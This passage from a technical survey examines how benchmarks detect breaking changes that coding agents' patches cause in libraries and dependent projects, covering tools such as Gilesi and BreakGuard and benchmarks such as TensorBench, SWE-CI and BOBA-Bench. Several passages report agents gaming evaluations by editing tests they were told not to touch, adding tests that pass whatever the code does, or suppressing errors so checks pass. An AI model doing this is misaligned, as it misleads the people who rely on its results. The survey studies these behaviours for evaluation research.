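Gilesi detected every case the tests did, plus ten more. In one of the ten, a project used the library to describe an error and included the description in a GitHub issue. The replaced method returned null, so the issue lacked the important information, but the test checked only how the issue's text began. In another, a project that converts web tables to spreadsheets produced one with missing rows. Its test checked only that the conversion finished without an error.

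The tests did much better here than the 47% that Hejderup and Gousios measured, probably because deleting a method's whole body is far more drastic than changing one operator. Monce and colleagues expect Gilesi to have a larger advantage on subtler faults, but they haven't tested this. The seven cases that Gilesi missed involved methods with effects beyond their return value, such as writing output, and methods that already returned the default value.

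Gilesi, like Uppdatera, also reports changes that the task requires, such as the corrected week calculation, and this is the more serious problem for a benchmark. Random values, the current time and concurrency can also change a snapshot. Monce and colleagues removed some of this noise by discarding tests whose snapshots differed between two identical runs.

### Generating tests from each use of the library

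Gilesi can't record a call that no test makes. The developers of *BreakGuard* therefore used language models to write the missing tests. The tool works in four steps:

1. It finds every method in the dependent project that calls the library.
2. For each of these methods, it asks a model to write a set of tests covering normal, boundary and error cases. It forbids mocks, so the tests have to use the real library.
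3. It runs the tests with the old version of the library and keeps those that compile and pass.
4. It runs the remaining tests with the new version, where a failure counts as a detected break.

PatchDiff, discussed earlier, prompts its model to find a difference between two patches. BreakGuard doesn't give its model the changes to the library. This makes the task harder, but the same tests can check any later update or any agent's patch.

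The developers evaluated the tool on 89 real breaks from *BUMP*, using three models and three amounts of context. The best combination, GPT-4o with the full source code of the class containing each method, detected 27 of the 89 breaks (30.3%). It cost an average of $0.90 per case, with a median of about $0.09.

The main obstacle was producing valid tests. GPT-4o wrote them for only 16.8% of the 5,790 methods, and about two thirds of its test files didn't compile. It produced no valid tests in 58 of the 89 cases. In the other 31 cases, its tests detected the break 27 times. The model had one attempt at each test and wasn't given the compiler's error messages. Current coding agents routinely run code and correct such errors, so they would probably produce many more valid tests.

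Getting more of the generated tests to compile wouldn't necessarily help detect behavioural breaks. Across all the models and settings, 3,566 generated tests detected a break. Of these, 3,390 (95.1%) stopped because a class or method was missing, and only 25 (0.7%) failed because a value was wrong. BreakGuard mostly detected structural problems, although a few of these, such as a class missing from an indirect dependency, don't appear in the signatures of the library the project calls.

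The developers also studied 2,111 tests from cases where every generated test missed the break. In 78.4% of these tests, the program never even loaded the class that had changed. They inspected 80 of the remaining tests by hand and found three causes:

| Why the test missed the break | Tests |
|---|---:|
| The library failed silently, and the test didn't check for the effect | 37 |
| The test caught the error itself or called a different method | 32 |
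| The test used inputs that the change didn't affect | 11 |

For example, after an update to the logging library SLF4J, some projects' log messages disappeared without an error. The generated tests called the logging method and passed because it didn't crash. In another case, the method `getString` had started to behave differently when the stored value was a number, but the model tested it only with text.

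The 30.3% can't be compared directly with the detection rates for developers' tests, because the evaluation used only breaks that a project's existing tests had already caught. The researchers used those test failures to confirm that the breaks were real. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how many additional breaks the generated tests would find.

### Testing libraries that agents have repaired

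Most of this evidence concerns changes made by people or planted faults. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to changes made by coding agents. It used old projects that once passed their own tests but failed them with current versions of their dependencies and of Python or Java. The agents had to make each project work again by editing its source code. The systems tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex.

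Lin and colleagues examined whether people could use 34 unmaintained Python libraries whose original tests passed after an agent's repair. They installed each library in a fresh environment and wrote scripts that used it realistically. Each script called at least one function related to the original failure and checked returned values, errors or other effects. If a maintained project still depended on the library, they also tried a small task that used both.

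| Result for the 34 libraries | Libraries |
|---|---:|
| The patch was unrelated to the failure, or the library hadn't needed repair | 5 |
| The library failed in realistic use | 7 |
| It worked, but further tests found that the repair had broken something | 5 |
| It worked, and the further tests found only older problems or problems from elsewhere | 5 |
| It worked, and the further tests found no problems | 12 |

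Of the 22 libraries that worked in realistic use, five (23%) had a regression that the repair caused and the original tests missed. One repair caught errors too broadly, and another lost the history of the programs that the library had run. A third stopped reporting when web addresses failed to load. Hiding these errors resembles the date library's change from ValueError to None.

The 23% is not an estimate of how often agents' patches break dependent projects. The sample is small, and the tasks were unusual because the agents had to adapt whole projects to a new environment. Lin and colleagues also aimed their further tests at the behaviour each patch had touched, so the tests were likely to find problems that ordinary dependents might never encounter.

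Installing a library fresh catches problems that tests inside the repository can miss. Some of the seven libraries that failed in realistic use were missing data files or programs once installed, although the original tests ran in a repository that had them. An agent could easily cause this kind of break by moving a file.

Testing a dependent can also reveal a problem in the dependent itself. PyCG, a tool that maps which Python functions call each other, crashed on import under Python 3.13. Once that was fixed, it crashed during normal use, a fault that its 29 unit tests didn't detect. GPT-5.2 repaired both faults, but Scalpel, a code-analysis library that uses PyCG, still needed a two-line change to its own code because it relied on the same missing Python module. A benchmark that doesn't run the dependent's tests before applying the agent's patch could wrongly attribute such a failure to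 the patch. Here, that baseline run was impossible in the new environment because PyCG didn't work there before the repair.

Another advantage of dependent projects' tests is that an agent can't adapt them to its own changes if they are in a repository it never sees. Lin and colleagues told agents not to edit tests, but 38% to 53% of the apparent successes of the four Claude Code systems disappeared when the researchers removed the test edits. For GPT-5.2 in Codex, the figure was 4%.

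### Which projects would notice the date library's changes

Suppose that the two projects that use the invented date library have the following tests:

```python
# project one: load_event calls parse(field, tz="UTC")
def test_event():
    assert load_event("2021-01-04").day == 4

# project two: import_rows catches ValueError and fills rejected
def test_good_rows():
    assert import_rows(["2021-01-04"]) == [date(2021, 1, 4)]

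def test_bad_row():
    import_rows(["2021-01-04", "not a date"])    # must not crash
```

The test in project one fails with the patched library. It would catch the rename even if it checked nothing about the result, because the error stops the program. A generated test that only calls `load_event` would also catch it, so BreakGuard's approach would suit this change well.

Both of project two's tests pass with the patched library. The first uses only a valid date. The second gives `parse` a malformed date but checks only that the import finishes. The import does finish, but its results now include None. The second test would catch the change if it had one more line, such as `assert rejected == ["not a date"]`. A tool like Gilesi for Python could catch it without that line, because the recorded result of `parse("not a date")` changes from a ValueError to None.

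Other dependents would react differently:

| What the dependent's test does | Renamed `tz` | None instead of ValueError |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the time zone by name | Fails | Passes |
| Passes the time zone by position | Passes | Passes |
| Replaces `parse` with a simple mock | Passes | Passes |
| Uses a malformed date and checks only for a crash | Passes | Passes, but the recorded values differ |
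| Uses a malformed date and checks that the project rejects it | Fails only if it also passes `tz` by name | Fails |

To have a good chance of catching both changes, a benchmark needs at least one dependent that uses the parameter's name and one that tests its own handling of bad input. The library's most popular dependents may include neither. Searching dependents' code for `tz=` would quickly find candidates for the first kind. The second kind is harder to search for because many projects catch ValueError without testing what happens next.

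The project mentioned earlier that adds seven days to compensate for the original bug could also have a test that fails, even if the agent corrected the week calculation and changed nothing else.

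## Telling requested changes from collateral breaks

A project that adds seven days to week dates to work around a date library's bug will break when someone fixes that bug, however carefully they do it. To count collateral breaks, a benchmark has to separate unavoidable breaks like this one from careless ones.

### Why "nothing else broke" is hard to specify

A target test checks a particular case, such as that `parse("2021-W01-1")` returns 4 January 2021. The requirement that nothing else broke covers every other text someone could pass to `parse`, every other function in the library, and every program that calls them. Tests can only sample these uses, so they can reveal a break but can't rule one out, however many pass.

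Some good patches can't meet the requirement, because their tasks call for a break. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reused SWE-bench's tasks to study how well agents write tests. It found that the reference patches made an average of 1.5 existing tests per task fail, out of about 123. In one task, 607 tests went from passing to failing, roughly a fifth of all such failures across the 1,983 tasks. These counts don't separate tests that had to fail because the issue asked for new behaviour from tests that failed because the developer was careless.

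Users also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised them, which may include how fast a function runs. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, promised or not. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. In the extreme case, every change breaks somebody's code. Many libraries are probably far from this extreme, since dependent projects in the Go study used few of the items that had broken.

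### Three boundaries

A benchmark therefore has to limit what the agent must preserve. It could protect the documented interface, the behaviour that existing tests check, or the uses it finds in dependent projects. Each choice gives the wrong verdict in some cases:

| What the agent must preserve | What happens | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Documented interface | `parse` has always ignored spaces around a date, but the documentation doesn't mention this. While correcting the week calculation, the agent makes `parse` reject such dates, and many spreadsheet imports fail. | No break |
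| Tested behaviour | A developer once copied the library's output into a test, which therefore expects `parse("2021-W02-1")` to return 4 January. The agent's correct patch returns 11 January. | Break |
| Observed use | The project that adds seven days gets wrong dates after the agent corrects the week calculation. | Break |

Tests and dependent projects can also miss real breaks that are outside the sample, as the library's own tests missed the renamed `tz` parameter.

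Documentation is the fairest of the three sources for blaming an agent, because the agent can usually read it in the repository. But the spaces example shows that it isn't enough. The issue gave the agent no reason to change how `parse` treats spaces, and leaving that behaviour alone would have had no downside. It therefore makes sense to use all three sources to find possible breaks, then consider whether the task justified each one.

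### Old tests can be out of date

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, give real examples of tests that produce misleading results after a change. They built TEBench, a benchmark of 314 commits from ten Java projects, in which agents update a project's tests after its code has changed. For each commit, they ran the old tests on the new code and compared the results with the developers' own test edits.

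A test is "breaking" if it fails with the new code and the developers revised it. A "stale" test still passes, but the developers revised it to check the new behaviour properly.

One commit changed how jsoup, a library for processing web pages, lays out its output. If blank text comes before the first link or similar element in a block, jsoup now puts that element on a new, indented line. Three old tests failed because they were written for the previous layout. A benchmark that required every old test to pass would count three regressions in a correct patch. Another test, `unwrap()`, removed the line breaks before comparing the output, so it passed without checking the new layout. The developer rewrote it to compare the formatted text directly.

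Breaking tests occurred in 172 of the 314 tasks (54.8%) and stale tests in 207 (65.9%). Shang and colleagues kept only commits that changed both code and tests, and only if the test changes affected the results or the coverage, so these aren't rates for ordinary patches.

SWE-bench excludes tests that fail with the reference patch. This removes tests that the requested change breaks, but not stale tests, because they still pass with that patch. Using the developers' revised tests helps with both kinds, but only where the developers noticed that a test needed revising.

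Agents aren't yet a reliable guide to which tests are out of date, so an agent's decision to rewrite a failing test is weak evidence that the test was obsolete. Shang and colleagues tried seven combinations of agents and models, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 39% to 44% of the agents' test changes matched the developers' choice of what to change. The average F1 was 59.9% for breaking tests and 35.8% for stale ones. In the jsoup case, the agents repaired the three failing tests, but none of the agents shown in detail updated `unwrap()`.

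### Subtracting what the task allows

The collateral breaks in a patch are all its breaks minus those that the task allows. In set notation, C = B \ A, where B contains the breaks in the agent's patch, A the allowed breaks and C the collateral ones. For the date library, B has three members:

- `parse` returns dates seven days later for text in week notation.
- Callers can no longer pass the time zone as `tz`.
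- Bad input produces None instead of a ValueError.

The change to week dates is on the list because it alters the results that existing programs receive. The task allows this change, so it is in A, and the other two are in C.

The subtraction works only if the breaks are described specifically enough. If a tool reports just that "the behaviour of `parse` changed", the allowance for week dates would also excuse the None result. If a tool instead lists every date whose result changed as a separate break, the allowance would have to cover thousands of items.

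Allowed breaks are optional, so an agent that solves the task without breaking anything shouldn't lose marks for it.

### Four ways to decide what a task allows

The easiest way to set the allowance is to run the same checks on the reference patch and allow every break they detect. If the original developer of the date library corrected only the week calculation, the shifted week dates appear in both patches. Subtracting the reference patch's breaks from the agent's then correctly leaves the rename and the None result.

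In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison. In some tasks, they remove the body of a function from a real project and have an agent write it again. They compare the function's signature, its documentation and the surrounding code with the original, and count unintended differences as violations. They don't compare the new function body in these tasks, because correct solutions can differ. This works well because the agent has no reason to change anything outside the body, whereas a typical GitHub issue leaves many more choices open.

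A person could instead list what may change and what must stay the same for each task. For the date library, the list might read: "`parse` may return different dates for week notation. Its parameters, its errors and all its other results must stay the same." The closest precedent is the list of requirements and interfaces that accompanies tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. But Deng and colleagues based the requirements partly on the reference patch, and a person who did the same could copy the original developer's mistakes into the list.

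The benchmark's designers would also have to decide whether to show the agent the list. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for unauthorised actions, argues against showing it. Users rarely list what is off limits, and an agent given such a list only has to match its actions to the text instead of working out the boundaries. A hidden list is more realistic, but it's fair only if a careful developer could infer its contents from the issue, the documentation and the code.

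The permitted version level described earlier can also serve as the allowance. It takes less writing than a list and would flag both the rename and the None result, but it's too permissive for tasks that permit a major version change.

Finally, maintainers or a model could judge each break individually. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures harm that coding agents cause while completing tasks, has a written rule that would suit this purpose. It classes an outcome as unintended if four conditions all hold:

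1. The user didn't explicitly request it.
2. A careful, competent agent could have completed the task without it.
3. It violates a normal expectation about the situation or about safety.
4. It results from a plausible misreading of the instructions, or from the agent overstepping its authority.

The rename meets all four conditions because nobody requested it, the bug fix didn't need it, callers normally expect parameter names to stay the same, and the agent was tidying code it had only been asked to correct. The None result meets them for similar reasons. The shifted week dates fail the first two. The condition about a careful agent is especially useful because issues often don't mention breaks that every correct solution must make.

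### How reliable the judges are

People often disagree about whether a patch is correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 works on how researchers evaluate patches, describes a study by Le and colleagues in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches. All five agreed on 118 of them (62.4%).

Some of the disagreement may be about details. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers rated the human reference patches on average about 90% of the way to being acceptable, even though they rejected many of them. Maintainers would probably agree more often on whether a task needed one particular break, because that is a narrower judgment than assessing a whole patch.

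Model judges make mistakes too, but researchers can measure how many. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find tasks whose target tests demand details that the task description leaves open. The judges saw only the description and the tests. Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on 112 tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and 94 that reviewers and agents' results both indicated were fine. When a task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it, the judges caught 89% of the strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fine ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% but wrongly flagged 18%.

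These figures come from a different task, so they don't show how well models would judge whether a break is necessary. The same method could measure that if maintainers first labeled a set of breaks as necessary or unnecessary. Their labels would also need checking. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4%.

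### Where subtracting the reference patch goes wrong

Subtracting the reference patch's breaks from the agent's is a convenient way to allow for requested changes, but it can also hide careless breaks. Suppose the date library's original developer also renamed `tz` to `timezone` while correcting the week calculation. The agent's rename would then not be counted, although project one would still crash. Developers do make such mistakes, as the survey of popular Rust packages showed.

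However, this affects an agent's score only if the agent makes the same unnecessary break as the developer. Two programmers working separately would probably not do this often. A model that saw the reference patch during training might repeat the developer's break, and OpenAI found such contamination in SWE-bench Verified.

The opposite error is to penalise a valid design because it differs from the developer's. Suppose an issue reports that `parse("03/04/2021")` returns 3 April on some computers and 4 March on others, depending on their language settings. The user wants it to behave the same everywhere. The reference patch raises a ValueError for ambiguous dates, while the agent's patch always reads the day first. Both fulfil the request, and both must change the result for some existing callers. But the agent's break isn't in the reference patch, so subtracting the reference patch's breaks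 from the agent's would leave it counted as collateral.

Existing target tests have this problem. In one Django task that Aggarwal and Hu describe, a form field for choosing dates crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. The issue asked for the crash to stop but didn't specify what the field should return. The test requires exactly "0-0-0" because the reference patch returns that text. Returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. Names can cause the same problem. In a task from the Python library attrs, described in *SWE-Factory* (2025), the test imports a new function called `to_bool`, so the same function under another name would fail.

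Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as too strict. To check the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the target tests. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. When they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, only 29% of such patches passed. Weaker tests could therefore explain part of the 61%, but probably not all of it.

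Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- When researchers used the reference patches to strengthen SWE-bench Verified's tests for *SWE-ABS* (2026), 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) received tests that depended on details of the reference patch. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests would reject.
- According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4% of the tasks it audited had tests that reject working solutions. But OpenAI selected 138 tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.
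- METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the automated grader. They found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues involved. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

These estimates mostly concern the new behaviour that a task requests. They show that a single reference patch is often only one of several acceptable designs, but they do not measure how often those designs break different parts of the existing interface. For a narrow bug fix, the acceptable designs may break mostly the same parts.

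Changing the date-library task shows how the four allowances differ:

| Allowance | Agent renames `tz` while correcting weeks | The reference patch renames `tz` too | Agent renames `tz` while ending support for two-digit years | Agent reads ambiguous dates day first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | Flagged | Wrongly allowed | Flagged, unless the reference patch also renames it | Wrongly flagged |
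| Written list | Flagged | Flagged, unless the writer copied the reference patch | Flagged | Allowed, if the writer anticipated this design |
| Version level | Flagged | Flagged | Wrongly allowed | Allowed, if the task permits a major release |
| Judgement | Flagged | Probably flagged | Probably flagged | Probably allowed |

A benchmark that uses the reference patch to decide which interface breaks were requested may accept breaks the task didn't need. To measure how often this happens, researchers could run interface comparisons and dependent projects' tests on the reference patches and ask maintainers which of the resulting breaks were necessary. They could then count how many of the unnecessary breaks also appear in agents' patches.

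To measure how often comparison with a reference patch penalises valid designs, researchers need several accepted solutions to the same issue. Wu and colleagues recommend building datasets that include them. Researchers could take each of the other solutions, remove the breaks it shares with the reference patch, and ask maintainers to review the rest. Any remaining break that the maintainers consider justified is a false alarm.

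Such a dataset could also improve the allowance, since a benchmark could allow any break that appears in at least one accepted solution. Each additional solution would make the benchmark less likely to penalise a valid design, but more likely to allow a careless break.

### From a difference to an error

Wu and colleagues argue that a difference in behaviour shouldn't count as an error until someone has compared it with the requirements. A reference patch is evidence of what the developers intended, but it also contains incidental choices. In their view, the evidence of an error is strongest when the task covers the input and the expected result follows from the requirement. Otherwise, the difference is only a reason to investigate.

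In the date library, returning None for `parse("not a date")` is an error because it contradicts the documentation. But if someone passes the number 20210104 to `parse`, which expects text, a changed result may not matter.

False alarms were common in one study that Wu and colleagues discuss. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus ran generated tests on 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, and found 16 disagreements with the reference patches. Inspection showed that ten of the labels were wrong and the other six disagreements were false alarms, with causes such as invalid inputs and peculiarities of the reference patches. Inspection doesn't always settle the question. Wang and colleagues couldn't classify 51 of 77 patches when they checked PatchDiff's results.

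Comparing a patch with the old code instead of the reference patch has the same problem. Wu and colleagues warn that tests whose expected results come from a faulty program can preserve the fault. For the date library, BreakGuard could keep a generated test that expects "2021-W01-1" to give 28 December 2020, because the test passes with the old version. That test would fail once an agent corrected the bug.

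A correct patch can also expose an older fault. Wu and colleagues mention one that fixed its target bug but triggered an unrelated defect already in the program. A benchmark's designers could hold the agent responsible for any new crash, or only for faults that its own edits introduced.

Wu and colleagues recommend recording uncertain cases separately instead of forcing them into "correct" or "incorrect". Under this approach, a benchmark would label each break as allowed, collateral or undecided. Counting undecided breaks as allowed would raise agents' scores on poorly documented projects, where fewer breaks are clearly wrong. Counting them as collateral would penalise agents for gaps the maintainers left in the documentation.

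## What has been measured of coding agents

Researchers have measured breakage by coding agents mainly in two ways. One study looked for changed functions and classes in real pull requests, and several benchmarks count the existing tests that agents' patches break. None of this work compares whole public interfaces or runs the tests of dependent projects, so it misses some of the breakage agents could cause.

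### Interface breaks in real pull requests

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, compared pull requests by coding agents with pull requests by people. They used AIDev, a dataset of contributions to GitHub projects, and limited the study to Python projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. The agents were Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and OpenAI Codex. The method had four steps:

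1. Keep the pull requests that AIDev labels as new features, bug fixes, performance work, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or chores (routine upkeep). This left 4,798 by agents and 1,026 by people.
2. Split them into file patches, meaning the edits that one commit makes to one file, and discard tests, examples and other files outside the core Python code. This left 23,333 file patches by agents and 36,991 by people.
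3. Take each block of changed lines and reconstruct the code before and after the edit.
4. Compare the two versions using 17 patterns of breaking change from the research behind AexPy, the Python tool described earlier.

The main measure is the share of file patches with at least one break:

| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance work | 4.12% | 0.90% |
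| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people when building software but riskier when maintaining it. They count performance work as building, although agents caused breaking changes much more often than people did in that work. The 0.90% rate for people may reflect only a few breaking changes, since performance work is probably a small share of the pull requests.

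Two of the researchers checked 94 of the flagged patches by hand. One confirmed 90 of them and the other confirmed 88, so the tool rarely flags an edit that doesn't match its patterns. The researchers didn't check a sample of unflagged patches, so the number of missed breaks is unknown.

### Whether agents really break less than people

The overall comparison is hard to interpret because the human pull requests were much larger, with about 36 studied file patches each, against about 5 for agents. The 2,733 human file patches with a break came from only 21.2% of the human pull requests, roughly 13 per affected pull request, compared with about 1.5 for agents. A few very large human pull requests, such as ones that reorganise a whole package, could account for much of the 7.40% human rate.

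Counting pull requests instead of file patches gives 11.3% for agents and 21.2% for people. This limits the influence of a few huge pull requests, but a pull request that touches more files still has more chances to break something. The two groups also worked on different tasks, possibly in different projects. People may have done the redesigns and left narrower tasks to agents. A fairer comparison would match pull requests by project, size and type of task.

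Looking at fragments of code causes other errors. Suppose an agent moves the date library's `parse` to a new file:

```diff
# dates/_core.py
-def parse(text, tz=None):
-    ...

# dates/_parsing.py (new file)
+def parse(text, tz=None):
+    ...

# dates/__init__.py
-from dates._core import parse
+from dates._parsing import parse
```

Users can still call `dates.parse`, but a tool that examines only the first fragment would probably report a removed function. Refactoring often moves code, so this error could raise the refactoring rates in particular. Ferdous and colleagues also acknowledge that fragments make it hard to recognise nested functions, which outside code can't call. They used fragments because AexPy and similar tools need complete versions of the code. Git stores those versions, so a follow-up study could retrieve them and run Griffe.

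The study also counts breaks that affect no other project. Many Python projects on GitHub are applications that no other project imports, so renaming a function in one affects only that application.

The study also does not separate collateral breaks from requested ones. A chore can consist of deleting functions that the maintainers deprecated a year earlier, and the agents' 9.35% may include many such removals. Like interface comparison in general, the method would miss breaks such as the date library's None result.

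The study is good evidence that agents change existing definitions in real projects, but only weak evidence that they do so less often than people. The opposite result for refactoring and chores is worth testing again with complete versions, because users would normally expect those tasks to leave the interface unchanged.

Ferdous and colleagues also describe a "confidence trap". Nearly all the agents' pull requests in AIDev have a confidence score between 8 and 10, and the break rate was 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10. The researchers treat the score as the agent's confidence in its work, but five competing products are unlikely to rate their pull requests on the same scale. The score may instead reflect how certain the dataset's labelling process was about the type of task, in which case there would be no reason to expect it to predict breaks.

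### Tests broken by a single patch

Benchmarks can avoid some of these problems by giving every agent the same tasks. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, a Python library for calculations with large arrays of numbers. In all but five tasks, the agent has to add a new feature. A patch succeeds only if it passes the project's full test suite and every test the agent added.

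Claude Opus 4.7 caused a regression, breaking at least one existing test, in 16% of the tasks, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.6. For some other agents, the rate can be calculated from their failed tasks, because a patch with a regression can't pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 136 of the 199 tasks, and 65.4% of those failures included a regression, so its rate was about 45% of all tasks. The same calculation gives about 28% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

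These rates are well above the 7.8% of accepted SWE-bench patches that failed when Wang and colleagues ran all the tests. One reason is that they considered only patches that had already passed the selected tests, while Yan and Kjolstad counted every attempt. Another is that many Scorch features need edits to its compiler, which all its operations share, so one small mistake can break calculations unrelated to the new feature.

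Each task description also included an instruction not to run the test suite. The benchmark didn't enforce this, but an agent that obeyed had no easy way to notice a regression. Developers normally let agents run the tests, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

An agent's own tests can miss what its patch breaks. In 19 of GPT-5.5's 82 failures, every test the agent had written passed but an existing test failed. A grader that checked only the new feature would have accepted those patches.

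Agents could also hide a regression by weakening an existing test, since the grading program keeps their edits to the tests. Two language models checked the runs for this and three other ways of gaming the grade. They found such behaviour in at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents. The rates were higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.4%) and Qwen3-Coder (17.0%), mostly because these agents added tests that would pass whatever the code did.

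### Breaks over many rounds of work

A single patch shows little about what happens when an agent keeps working on the same project. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. The agents work in rounds:

1. The benchmark runs the later version's tests on the current code.
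2. An "architect" agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements.
3. A "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them.

The process ends when all the tests pass or after 20 rounds. Neither agent may run tests, so they learn about a regression only from the next round's results.

The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which no passing test broke in any round. Most of the 20 models scored below 0.25, meaning they broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5.

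These results look worse than TensorBench's partly because the agents had up to 20 rounds in which to break something. If every task took 20 rounds and the risk were the same in each, a zero-regression rate of 0.25 would mean a 6.7% risk per round, and a rate of 0.5 would mean 3.4%. Stronger models often finish early, so part of their advantage comes from working for fewer rounds.

SWE-CI's main score can hide regressions because it depends on the total number of passing tests. Suppose 80 of 100 tests pass at the start and all 100 should pass at the end. An agent that fixes 15 tests and breaks 5 ends up with 90 passing, so it has closed half the gap:

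(90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.5

An agent that fixes 10 tests and breaks none gets the same 0.5, though a user who depended on one of the five functions the other agent broke would see a large difference between the two. The final score averages these values over the rounds, optionally giving later rounds more weight.

The researchers also report that regressions become more frequent in later rounds, based on a positive correlation in 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence, because if the direction for each model were a coin toss, 12 or more would be positive about a quarter of the time.

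### New features keep coming while old ones break

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses larger steps. It divides the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of commits that together achieve one development goal. The projects span five programming languages and include scikit-learn, the search tool ripgrep and the command shell nushell. An agent implements each milestone from a written specification, starting from the code it has already written. Some milestones become available only after the agent has submitted the ones they depend on. On average, the benchmark checks each milestone with 17 target tests and 6,218 regression tests.

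Each milestone's score combines recall, the share of target tests the agent fixed, with precision, which falls as the agent breaks more regression tests. The best average score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the agent framework OpenHands. When agents started every milestone from the developers' code instead of their own, scores were above 80%. The difference was largest for scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% starting from the developers' code and 21.1% starting from its own.

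Agents kept delivering new features, so cumulative recall rose almost in a straight line. Cumulative precision, which reflects how well they preserved old behaviour, levelled off for every agent because later milestones added almost nothing to it.

The plateau reflects old breaks that nobody repaired as well as new ones, so agents did not necessarily become more careless. A regression test that breaks at the third milestone can still be failing at the tenth, where it would lower precision again. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers traced each broken test through the later milestones. Failures inherited from earlier work and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share as the project went on. A count of newly broken tests per milestone would separate new breaks from old ones.

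### Two nushell patches

Two of the SWE-Milestone patches for nushell, a Rust project, passed the tests for the requested change but damaged the code's internal or public interfaces.

In one task, nushell had to report an error when a script used `break` or `continue` outside a loop. The reference patch used the method `is_in_loop()` to detect this, and made an exception for one known false alarm. The agent deleted `is_in_loop()`, removed the checks that would have used it, and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because another function, `push_break()`, happened to catch the misplaced statement later.

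cargo-semver-checks would report the deletion if code outside the package could call `is_in_loop()`. Deng, Chen and colleagues call the method an API, but they object to the deletion because it hampers future work on nushell's own compiler. That suggests an internal helper, in which case the tool would correctly report nothing. The damage would then be a problem for nushell's maintainers and not for dependent projects.

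The other task concerned commands that can produce several types of output. When a command's output has the wrong type, nushell creates an error called `OutputMismatch`, which records the type it expected. The agent changed how it stored that type. In simplified form:

```rust
// before the patch, and with the reference patch
OutputMismatch { expected: Type }

// with the agent's patch
OutputMismatch { expected: String }

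// code that handles the error
if let OutputMismatch { expected: Type::Int } = error {
    suggest_conversion();
}
```

The agent's patch passed all the target tests, but it stops the last part from compiling because `expected` is now ordinary text. A developer could still search for "int", but that would fail as soon as someone reworded the text.

The researchers describe this as damage to a public API. If outside code can use the field, the change breaks source compatibility, but cargo-semver-checks would probably miss it because the tool can't yet compare types reliably. Compiling a dependent project that handles the error this way would reveal the break, as would the witness programs that the Rust Project plans to generate.

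An interface comparison might therefore have flagged neither patch.

### Twenty requests in a row

The most detailed measurements come from BOBA-Bench, the benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). It contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python repositories. For each request, a language model wrote a specification from the tests that the original developers had added. Models from three families then checked that the specification covered what the hidden tests check.

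The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. It can run code and write tests, but it never sees the hidden tests or their results. Nobody tells it that the requests form a chain. After each request, the grading program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests. It records a regression if a test that passed before the request fails afterward.

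Some old tests become obsolete as a project develops, so the grading program drops an earlier request's test once the developers' own later code fails it. For 65% of the requests, at least one earlier test had already been dropped. This applies the reference-patch allowance from the previous section to a whole project history, and it can penalise valid designs in the same way.

Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models eight times on every chain. A chain counts as complete if all the hidden tests pass at the end, even if something broke and the agent repaired it along the way:

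| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure along the way | Attempts with a regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
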